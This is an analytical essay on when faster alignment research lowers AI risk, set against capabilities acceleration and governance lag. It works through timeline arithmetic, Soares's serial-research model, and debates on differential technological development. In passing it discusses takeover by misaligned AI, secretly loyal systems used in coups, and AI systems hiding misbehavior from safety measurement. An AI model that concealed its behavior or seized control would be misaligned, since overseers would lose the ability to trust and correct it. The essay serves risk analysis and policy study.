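# When faster alignment research reduces AI risk and when it adds to it: relative speed, shortened timelines and governance lag

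## Alignment, capabilities and governance: the background

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and to check that they do. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Faster alignment research can reduce risk, because an AI that does what its developers intend is safer. But much of what speeds it up, such as faster computers and AI systems that write code and run experiments, also speeds up capabilities research, and it is far from obvious that lawmakers and regulators get faster too. Researchers therefore disagree about when faster alignment research reduces the danger from AI and when it adds to it.

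### Two kinds of research, and why their order matters

A standard example of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model trained only to predict text will continue a request in any way that resembles its training data, whether helpful or abusive. In RLHF, developers show people pairs of the model's answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a separate "reward model" that predicts what people will prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. In Constitutional AI, a variant from the AI company Anthropic, a written list of principles replaces many of the human raters, and the model uses the list to criticize and revise its own drafts. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) traces part of the incentive for such methods to Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that quickly picked up racial slurs and Holocaust denial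 from its users. Much of alignment research also involves testing models, for instance by checking whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think people are watching.

Work on training efficiency is an example of capabilities research. It produces algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed by roughly a factor of three each year. Developers have also increased the raw computation in their largest training runs by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. The two gains multiply, so "effective" training computation has grown more than tenfold a year. Efficiency work doesn't address what a model tries to do, so it makes trustworthy and treacherous systems alike easier to train.

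The order in which the two efforts succeed matters because of the arrival date, when someone first builds an AI that could cause irreversible catastrophe if it is misaligned or ungoverned. An alignment method that works on such a system would be very valuable a month before that date but may be useless a month after. Most engineering can develop safety methods after a technology is in use. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, broke up in flight several times in the 1950s, and other manufacturers studied the failures and built safer aircraft. In his earlier *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen calls this process a safety loop and observes that it works best when the harm to customers is quick and visible. It works badly for harms that are slow, diffuse or borne by third parties, and it cannot work if nobody survives to learn from the accident.

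### Governance

Governance here means the external rules and institutions that limit what developers and users may do with an AI system. Testing rules require developers to look for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, and a power to block releases makes it possible to act on the results. Outside auditors check that developers ran the tests as described, and international agreements reassure governments that restraint at home will not simply give the lead to a rival abroad. These measures take time because people have to draft, vote, hire and negotiate. Governance lag is the time between a risk appearing and working rules being in place to deal with it.

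Governance would still be needed if alignment succeeded. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that an entirely obedient system could still do enormous damage in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult. MacAskill and Moorhouse list further problems that an aligned AI would leave unsolved or solve too late, including the seizure of power by whoever controls the strongest systems, new weapons, and the legal standing of digital minds. Nielsen's favorite comparison is with fire. Societies made buildings safer, rather than matches, through materials, codes, alarms and inspections, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen expects the equivalent work outside AI systems to be slower and more expensive than work on the systems themselves, and he regards law and policy as only a small part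 of it.

### AI in late 2026

AI capabilities are advancing quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second among 148 models on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, when it was released on November 24, 2025. It has since dropped to 65th of 248, according to Epoch AI's profile of *Claude Opus 4.5*. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, removed his code editor after noticing that he had not used it for weeks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These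 abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the top two on the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for an employee. Safety methods also remain imperfect. Nielsen describes a group that made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent with only a few hundred dollars of further training.

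These systems have not reached what researchers call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument opens Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and could design machines better than itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the start of this process as AI systems handling the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to running experiments and refining the next model. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the company's September account.

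### Differential technological development

The wish to steer the order in which technologies appear is much older than AI. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests the Mohists of China's Warring States era as forerunners, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack to make aggression impractical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the modern principle in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent ruin.

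Bostrom argued that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on destructive machines that replicate in the wild could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the development of biological warfare agents. Bostrom classed a development that helps attack and defense equally as neutral for security, except when the work is done by countries "we identify as responsible".

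Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the principle in 2012. They argued that a good outcome from advanced AI depends partly on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value, which is not technological work in the usual sense. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", which favors risk-reducing ideas over risk-increasing ones. For AI, they wanted safety work to outpace capabilities work so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. Brian Tomasik took up the term in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* and tentatively favored speeding up the social sciences relative to technology as a whole. A later post for Convergence Analysis proposed a still wider category, "differential progress", which includes political changes such as the spread of democracy. The post also observed that advancing something protective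 usually meets less resistance than holding back something dangerous. This may help explain why it has been easier to win support for funding alignment research than for restraining capabilities.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, restated the principle in terms of relative timing. They cite low-emission technology as a precedent, because governments have advanced it ahead of the riskier alternatives it can replace. They see uses for the principle in research funding and regulation, and name AI and synthetic biology as promising areas to apply it.

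All of this assumes that someone can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. John von Neumann doubted this in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length. He argued that the methods that create the dangers are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones, so nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen's notes on Bostrom's principle include several examples of the difficulty. A good missile shield is a defence, but it also gives a country more reason to strike first, because the country has less to fear from retaliation. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack deters attackers because it threatens devastation. Some well-informed people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, because they might help people keep up with AI. Others found it equally obvious that the devices would let companies or governments dominate their users.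 Vaccines can also serve an aggressor who withholds them. Bostrom treated some forms of geoengineering as a danger to avoid, while other people count geoengineering among the remedies for climate change.

AI itself is the most awkward case. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous nanotechnology and the defenses against it. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and objects that it makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Yet he also finds it at least plausible that building defenses will require superintelligence, a prospect he calls unsettling.

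Bostrom granted that how much "we" can steer depends on who "we" are, and his exception for responsible countries doesn't specify who decides which countries are responsible. Nielsen adds that using more technology to fix the harms of technology shifts power toward the people who build it, while much of the public has little say. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too early. Bans can be worthwhile even if they don't stop everyone, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop.

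Nielsen ends up unsure whether the category is usable at all. He says it works for familiar things such as flame-retardant building materials but is hard to apply to new technologies, which are the ones it is meant for. He advises continually re-evaluating, with independent judges from different backgrounds. The aims of alignment research are easier to classify than those of a missile shield, and Nielsen counts successful alignment as a clear case of the principle. Its effects are harder to classify, so calling a project alignment research doesn't establish whether it reduces risk or adds to it. RLHF makes a chatbot less abusive but also makes it a better product, and by 2026 Nielsen believed that nearly all the technical alignment work at the leading laboratories also served their business goals.

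### Calendar time and researcher-years

Arguments about speed in this field often confuse calendar time with researcher-years. A researcher-year is the amount of work one researcher does in a year, so a hundred researchers produce a hundred researcher-years in one calendar year. AI widens the gap between the two. OpenAI's research organization now runs 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure counts running time rather than discoveries, so it does not mean that OpenAI's research is three times faster. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures of activity because research has many other bottlenecks.

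The gap between the pace of research and the pace of governance could grow very large. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. A month might then contain more researcher-years of work than a decade used to, but a parliament with a fixed timetable would still have only that month to respond.

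MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, but that human thought and institutional schedules are hard to speed up. They compare the change to the technology of the past century arriving on its usual dates while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

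When something speeds up alignment research, how much does it also speed up capabilities research, and how much calendar time does it leave for governance? When does the combined effect lower the risk of catastrophe, and when does it raise it?

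## The argument: when a faster alignment effort helps and when it does not

Faster alignment research lowers the risk if it produces a working method before dangerous AI arrives, without bringing that arrival so far forward that governance isn't ready. If alignment research was going to finish too late, speeding up alignment and capabilities equally doesn't fix that, and it can make governance late as well.

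Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made part of this argument in 2013. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, he argued that faster growth was probably bad news because he expected it to help AI research in general more than work on making AI safe. He wished that dangerous AI were due in 2055 rather than 2035. One reader objected that slowing all research in the same proportion would postpone the outcome without changing it. A reply called *Economic growth and parallelization of work* pointed out that growth also lets safety researchers do more in a day, so for them it is more like slowing time down. The reply made an exception for growth that speeds up some activities but not people's ability to think and prepare, but set this aside as a separate argument that was not obviously true. That argument is now the important one because AI systems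 do much of the research.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, come closest to stating the full argument. They give two reasons why handing AI research to AI systems could do net harm. First, safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. Second, people and institutions may not respond any faster as AI progress speeds up, which could leave them even less prepared than they are now. However, rapid progress might prompt policymakers to act, and AI forecasting tools might help them adapt.

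*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of intellectual work. If racing doubles the pace, developers replace each generation of models twice as quickly, and safety researchers have half as long to study and work with it. But many social processes "cannot be sped up arbitrarily". Neither work sets the argument out as a comparison of dates. The three-date version below is a reconstruction, which shows how much acceleration is too much.

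### Three dates

Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers will need A years to develop an alignment method that works on dangerous AI, governments will need G years to set up working rules and institutions, and somebody will build dangerous AI in C years. If alignment research becomes *a* times faster and capabilities research *c* times faster, the method is ready in A/a years and dangerous AI arrives in C/c years. Governance does not speed up, so it still takes G years.

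Alignment is in time when A/a ≤ C/c, which is the same as:

a/c ≥ A/C

Governance is in time when G ≤ C/c, which is the same as:

c ≤ C/G

For alignment, only the relative speed a/c matters. As Einhorn noted in a forum comment, slowing alignment research carries effectively the same risk as speeding up the arrival of AI by the same factor. For governance, only the speedup of capabilities research in calendar time matters, regardless of the speed of alignment research.

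Suppose, for illustration, that A is 12, C is 10 and G is 9. If nothing changes, governance is ready a year before dangerous AI arrives, and alignment is two years late. For alignment to be ready in time, the factor by which alignment research speeds up must be at least 1.2 (12/10) times the factor for capabilities research. If capabilities research speeds up by more than about 11% (10/9), governance is late.

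Suppose new funding makes alignment research 1.5 times faster and does not change the speed of capabilities research. Alignment is then ready in 8 years and governance in 9, both before dangerous AI arrives in year 10.

Now suppose that better coding tools double the speed of both alignment and capabilities. Speeding up both by the same factor is called uniform compression. Alignment is ready in 6 years, but dangerous AI arrives in 5. Alignment is now one year late instead of two, but researchers have still done only five-sixths of the work when the dangerous system appears. Governance, which was going to be a year early, is now four years late.

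The tools might instead help alignment more, making alignment research twice as fast and capabilities research only 1.2 times as fast. Alignment is then ready in 6 years, more than two years before dangerous AI arrives at 8.33 years. Governance is ready eight months after dangerous AI arrives.

Whether this uneven speed-up ends well depends on whether safety requires both alignment and governance or only one of them:

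| | Both required | Either is enough | Only alignment matters | Only governance matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Alignment 1.5 times as fast | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Both twice as fast | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Alignment twice, capabilities 1.2 times as fast | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

If safety requires both alignment and governance, the uneven speed-up ends in catastrophe, and if either is enough, it ends safely. In both cases, the result is the same as with no speed-up. The uneven speed-up prevents catastrophe only if alignment is enough without governance, and it causes catastrophe only if governance would have been enough without alignment. Uniform compression never prevents catastrophe, because it leaves a late alignment effort late and can only affect governance by making it late too.

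Alignment research can speed up too much, because some of its results also advance capabilities, an effect called spillover. Suppose every 10% added to the speed of alignment research adds 2% to the speed of capabilities research. Doubling the speed of alignment research then makes capabilities research 1.2 times as fast. This is the uneven speed-up, in which governance is late. If alignment research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, capabilities research becomes 1.1 times as fast. Alignment is then ready in 8 years and governance in 9, about a month before dangerous AI arrives. If more than a third of the percentage speed-up in alignment research carries over to capabilities research, no speed-up of alignment research gets both alignment and governance ready in time.

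*I Would Have Solved Alignment* criticizes people who take this worry too far. Almost any work on AI can be described as bringing dangerous AI closer, and its author thinks this has made the alignment community afraid even to publish alignment research. The example partly supports the complaint. With a spillover of one-fifth, a moderate push on alignment gets everything ready in time, but if researchers refuse to make that push for fear of spillover, alignment is two years late.

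Nobody knows the real dates, so suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 15 years from now. For simplicity, keep the alignment and governance dates fixed. With no speed-up, alignment and governance are both ready in time in 30% of cases, and at least one is ready in 60%. Making alignment research alone 1.5 times faster raises these chances to 60% and 70%. Doubling the speed of both alignment research and AI development lowers them to zero and 30%. The uneven speed-up raises them to 42% and 78%, so it is worth having whether safety requires both or only one. It made no difference in either case when the arrival date was fixed, but it helps here because alignment was more likely than governance to be late. It still does harm if safety depends only on governance, since the chance of governance being ready falls from 60% to 42%.

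Treating alignment as finished on a single date is also a simplification. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment cannot be solved once and for all, because people's values change, partly under the influence of AI, and because there are mathematical limits on certifying that a complex system will behave as intended in every situation. These limits concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a method that is good enough for a particular system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the first AGI might turn out well and a later, stronger one might not. They use a model from Joe Carlsmith in which developers have to keep the level of capability they can handle safely above the level they have reached. The comparison of speeds then applies again at each new level.

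The gap between AI capabilities and governance widens only if capabilities grow faster than the ability to control them, so rapid change alone does not show that governance is falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a world in which important new capabilities reach users faster than anyone can assess them and respond. Even there, existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior, or developers may hold back a release until the controls are ready.

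### Order, gradualness and distance from now

People who want AI to develop more slowly may want different things. Some want alignment methods and working rules to exist before dangerous AI does, and would be equally happy if this happened in 5 years or in 50. Speeding up alignment alone can achieve this order without delaying dangerous AI.

Others care about distance from now, the number of calendar years before dangerous AI arrives. More years give people time for preparations nobody has thought of yet, and for changes that are hard to schedule, such as new social norms or officials who grew up with the technology. In the example, uniform compression halves this distance, even though alignment and capabilities still finish in the same order.

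The three dates don't show how gradual progress is. Ten years of progress might consist of twenty modest advances, or of nine quiet years and one enormous leap. Unlike a single leap, modest advances give researchers something to study that resembles the dangerous system, and the accidents along the way may be small enough to learn from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that sudden gains leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. Rapid change might also give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them.

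These aims can conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that starting the most intense period of AI progress earlier might slow it down. If researchers find better algorithms now, fewer will be left to find once AI takes over the research, and a shortage of computing power will restrain progress sooner. The intense period would then arrive earlier but be more gradual. A ban on training large models while chip factories keep working could delay progress but make it more abrupt, because developers would have a stockpile of hardware ready when the ban ended. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists this "hardware overhang" among the factors that could make AI more dangerous.

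### The premises

The claim that faster research on both sides can do net harm rests on four premises:

1. The two research speeds rise together.
2. Governance doesn't speed up with them.
3. Safety requires governance even if researchers solve alignment.
4. An earlier arrival brings no gain in safety large enough to offset the lost time.

Whether alignment and capabilities speed up together has to be measured, and Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how quickly they automate each. Governance is slow by comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If governance sped up just as much as research, the order of the three dates would stay the same.

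An earlier arrival might not be worse, for several reasons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a trade-off in which delay gives safety research more time to accumulate, but the AI systems already in use pose a danger every month. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that advanced AI could also reduce other threats to humanity, so delaying it lowers the total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with those threats. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that the value of faster progress depends on what ends humanity. Progress that arrives a year sooner gives people an extra year of its benefits if humanity ends on a fixed calendar date, but if progress itself causes the end, that comes a year sooner too. The three-date argument assumes that AI causes the catastrophe, so the date of the catastrophe moves with research.

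The argument that uniform compression is harmful depends on the premise about governance. If alignment were all that mattered, doubling both speeds would only make dangerous AI arrive sooner, with alignment just as far from finished.

### Would solved alignment make governance unnecessary?

Many people who expect superintelligence think that nearly everything depends on alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as an all-or-nothing view, in which either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use AI to solve their other problems. Großmann sees the same emphasis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Such a halt would itself be an enormous feat of governance. Nate Soares, who works at the institute, wrote more cautiously in 2022 that enough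 technical mastery might in principle substitute for solving the social and political problems, but that a lot of things would still have to go right.

An obedient AI would also obey a dictator. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that the worst kinds of deliberate misuse depend on alignment, because a dictator can't rule through an AI that ignores orders. They think AI can in principle be aligned without making misuse easier, but that many current techniques plausibly do make it easier. Good governance therefore seems essential to them.

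One answer, which MacAskill and Moorhouse favor, is to write specifications for AI behavior that rule out helping anyone with an extreme power grab, even a legal one. This could prevent a good deal of misuse, but although alignment research can make a system follow its specification, it can't determine who writes it. If an AI is told both to uphold the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders, the writer must decide how sure the AI has to be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Somebody also has to check that the developer didn't secretly make an exception for itself.

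Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes that hidden exception as one of the dangers and recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. A secretly loyal system would be perfectly aligned with whoever planted the loyalty. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

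A coup might also come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could help people who already hold some power seize the rest before it could seize power by itself, because the task is easier with willing humans on the inside. If such a coup became possible in year 8 of the example, governance would be a year late even without any speed-up. Aligned superintelligence would not fix this when it arrived later, because the people who had seized power would control it.

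Everyone who can build a dangerous system also has to adopt the alignment method. In the uneven speed-up, they have two years and four months to do so between the method being ready and dangerous AI arriving. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, find it plausible that most developers care a lot about performance and not much about alignment. If so, adoption would depend on whether aligned models perform as well as the alternatives. Alignment researchers therefore face an awkward trade-off. A method that improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, will spread without any law, but it also gives companies more reason to build stronger models. A method that makes the product worse adds less to that incentive, but it may take a law to make everyone use it.

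Some harms could occur even if every developer used a perfect method. Großmann argues that alignment doesn't add up: systems that each do what their users intend can still produce bad results together, through competition and feedback between them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count five risks from AI that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- A misaligned AI takes over.
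- People misuse an aligned one.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
- A series of disruptions wears society down until it collapses.
- Competition leads people to hand over control bit by bit to AI systems that each do as they are told.

Alignment by itself removes only one of the five risks, takeover by misaligned AI. But the five may not be equally likely, and someone who thinks misaligned AI accounts for most of the danger can agree that all five exist and still believe that solving alignment would make the world much safer.

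Aligned AI might then help with the remaining risks. If it were far more capable than any person, it could detect attacks, find dangerous projects and help rival governments reach agreements that each could verify. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems should wait for such help. There is little point in searching for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon find far more of them. But help may come too late for other problems. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power in a world with superintelligence to a one-in-five chance of having all of it. They could agree to share power while neither knew who would win, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterward. New institutions and treaties can also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Procurement and privacy rules may also keep officials from using good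 advice.

A single aligned AI might be powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. This would address the risk from developers who don't adopt alignment methods, but it would also give whoever controlled that AI more power than any government has ever had. Relying on it is therefore justified only to the extent that this person or group can be trusted.

It seems more reasonable to conclude that some governance has to come first and the rest can wait. The urgent part would include safeguards against coups, a requirement to use alignment methods, and the power to halt a dangerous project. Property rights in other solar systems can probably wait, as long as nobody sends a spacecraft to claim them first. Suppose the urgent part takes 6 years instead of 9. Capabilities research could then be up to 1.67 times as fast (10/6) without making governance late. The uneven speed-up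 would be clearly good, because alignment and the urgent rules would both be ready in year 6, more than two years before dangerous AI. Uniform compression would still be a disaster, because dangerous AI would arrive in year 5.

The power to halt a project matters most, because it can make up for late alignment. With no speed-up, researchers would have time to finish alignment if the rules in force by year 9 could hold back dangerous AI from year 10 to year 12. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about testing, which takes up much of safety research: discovering that a model is dangerous achieves little if nobody can stop its release. If both kinds of research went twice as fast, alignment would need a delay of only one year to catch up, but no government would yet have the means to impose it, so the delay would depend on developers choosing to wait.

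## Research that cannot be hurried by adding people

Some research can't be sped up with more money or better tools, although the three-date example assumed that alignment research could be. A survey is parallel work because interviewers can split up the calls and make them at the same time. Developing general relativity was largely serial work, in which each step depended on the one before, and a hundred more physicists would not have finished it a hundred times sooner. If the remaining work on alignment is mostly serial, extra researchers can't make up for the time lost to an earlier arrival date.

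### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares illustrated this with a hypothetical in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 180 pieces that people can work on at the same time, each taking one person five years. The other 100 divide into four pieces of 25 person-years each. People can also work on these four at the same time, but each takes at least 25 years, however many people help.

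With 180 people, the parallel part takes five years. Soares thinks it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The whole project takes 25 years in either case. Forty good researchers could finish it in the same time, and 400 would be no faster. Four of the forty would take the long chunks, and the other 36 would each complete five short pieces.

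Now suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away, so alignment will be ready with a year to spare. A project that brings the arrival date forward by two years makes alignment a year late, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Alignment is late even though the project does 90% of the total work and removes only about 8% of the time available. Soares therefore rejects the common defense that research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities.

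How much harm losing two years does depends on when dangerous AI would arrive. If it were 40 years away, alignment would still be ready in time, and if it were 20 years away, alignment would be five years late even without the loss. But nobody knows the date, so each lost year lowers the chance that alignment is ready in time by the probability that the year would have been decisive. In the earlier example, dangerous AI was equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 15 years from now, and alignment, which needed 12 years, was ready in time in 30% of cases. If those 12 years are serial, bringing the arrival forward by one year lowers the chance to 20%, and parallel work cannot raise it again.

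Serial work also makes it harder to speed up both kinds of research equally. When both went twice as fast in that example, alignment was ready in year 6 and dangerous AI arrived in year 5. If the extra speed comes from adding people and the 12 years of alignment work are serial, alignment still takes 12 years and is ready seven years after dangerous AI arrives instead of one.

### Concepts, observations and researchers who don't "stack"

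Soares's main example of serial work is the search for the right concepts, such as a theory of how minds pursue goals. He compares it to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to spend years alone reworking the basic ideas. Sometimes even that isn't enough, because a field may grow up around subtly wrong concepts until a new generation learns enough from them to see the fault and is young enough to start again. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. A field that needs three such rounds is unlikely to complete them in five years, even if it becomes the most important field in the world.

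Studying the behavior of existing models is much easier to do in parallel. One team can test whether a model lies under pressure while another tests whether it follows instructions in Finnish, and neither has to wait for the other. Soares places much of modern alignment research between these extremes. Research that is closer to observing current systems benefits more from extra people.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky argued against faster economic growth because he expected work on safe, or "friendly", AI (FAI) to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight than work on unsafe AI. People building unsafe AI could cobble together many separate pieces and would gain more from raw computing power.

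It is much less clear how long the serial part would take. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compares serial research to building a skyscraper, where workers have to finish one story before starting the next. He counts this as a reason to begin early, but it is the factor he is least sure about. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Soares's 25 years is an assumption, which Soares himself considers optimistic. The breakthroughs he cites are famous partly because they were unusually hard.

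Some readers of the toy model doubted that alignment needs a deep theory. Engineering has sped up enormously in wartime, and engineers often make things work before anyone can explain them. Practical methods might be good enough to align the next generation of AI, which could then help people align the one after it. Defenders of the model replied that engineers can divide up a problem only after somebody has specified it, and that nobody has yet worked out what solving alignment would involve. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether practical methods are enough. If they are, the part of the work that has to be done in sequence may be short, and if not, a large workforce may spend years improving methods that fail on the systems that matter.

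Soares also claims that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many don't finish in a quarter of the time. Newcomers who can set a research direction tend to choose a new one. He thinks the research program of Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, doesn't help Yudkowsky's, and that other leading researchers don't speed up either program. Assistants and good support might make one of these people about twice as fast. But if every path takes 30 years, adding paths can't produce an answer sooner than 30 years after the first researcher began.

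Soares acknowledges that real paths differ in length, so more researchers help a little. Suppose each path is equally likely to take any time from 20 to 40 years. One researcher then needs 30 years on average, while the fastest of four needs 24. Quadrupling the number of researchers saves a fifth of the time, instead of the three-quarters it would save if they could divide the work evenly. But it could also make success more likely. If each path has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the chances are independent, ten researchers on separate paths have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Adding independent thinkers may therefore be worthwhile even if it barely shortens the wait.

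The evidence for the claim is thin. It consists mostly of Soares's impressions of a handful of people and his failed attempts to get researchers to combine their efforts. It also concerns people who choose research directions, so it has little bearing on large teams testing models.

### Are early years worth less?

If alignment researchers need advanced models to study, losing a year before those models exist may set their work back very little. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, an essay based on Soares's notes, one commenter compared alignment to the safety of nuclear fusion, which engineers can hardly study without the reactor. A theorist who guesses how a future AI will learn can't discover mistakes without testing the guess on a working system. Ord gives a related reason for waiting. Specific research done decades early could have less than a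 tenth of the value it would have if done later, because it may address the wrong problem or later tools may make it easy.

Soares replies that little calendar time will be left once the advanced models exist. Several groups will probably find the same ideas at about the same time, companies will publish or leak them, and eager developers will persuade themselves that it is safe to continue. Many more researchers may join by then, but they will mostly add parallel work.

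To compare the two positions, suppose the serial work takes five years and can start only when suitable models exist. If these models appear in year 4 and dangerous AI arrives in year 10, alignment is ready in year 9. If faster progress brings both the models and dangerous AI forward by two years, alignment is ready in year 7, still a year early, but governance, which needs nine years, is a year late. If progress instead speeds up only after the models appear, dangerous AI arrives in year 8 and alignment is late as well. The objection therefore removes the alignment case against early acceleration but strengthens the case against later acceleration.

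Another commenter considered a similar interval, the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this interval would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and thought that building systems close to the limit of what was technically possible might lengthen it, presumably by leaving less room for a sudden jump. Others asked why capabilities research by people who care about safety wouldn't bring the end of the interval forward as much as the beginning. The interval may not exist, because developers could produce a superintelligence by trial and error before they understood it.

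One participant suggested that people already knew roughly what the dangerous systems would be: very large language models trained with human feedback. That is more plausible in late 2026, when such models complete research tasks that would take a skilled person days. Researchers also have far more to study than they did in 2022. The dangerous systems may still be different, but the case for treating calendar time as of little value is now weaker.

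A single researcher may have almost no effect on when AGI arrives. The commenter who made the fusion comparison thought that OpenAI would delay AGI by a small but real amount if it left the race, and that a bright doctoral student who left would delay it by about nothing. A student who avoided thinking hard about how to improve AI would also learn much less, and could always leave an alarming discovery unpublished. The reply was that one person's expected effect on alignment is tiny too, so what matters is which effect is larger. In the example with an uncertain arrival date, bringing dangerous AI forward by one day lowers the chance that alignment is ready by about 0.03 percentage points, so 365 researchers who each did this would lower it by ten points.

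The same commenter had a stronger argument about groups. The commenter estimated that if the most worried fifth of capabilities researchers all moved to alignment, AI would slow by only 5% to 10%, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and much of the progress comes from computing power. The remaining researchers would be those who cared least about safety, and they might learn to ignore the alignment field. Yet with 26 years to go, a slowdown of that size would add between one and three years, which is about the margin that decides the outcome in Soares's model. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much influence the worried researchers would have had by staying.

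### AI that works faster than people

Faster workers can speed up serial work, even though extra people can't. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* explains that when ordinary productivity rises, one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided among themselves. Each researcher also gets further before a newcomer takes over and has to learn the subject from the beginning. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person could in principle get through a 25-year chain of reasoning in two and a half years.

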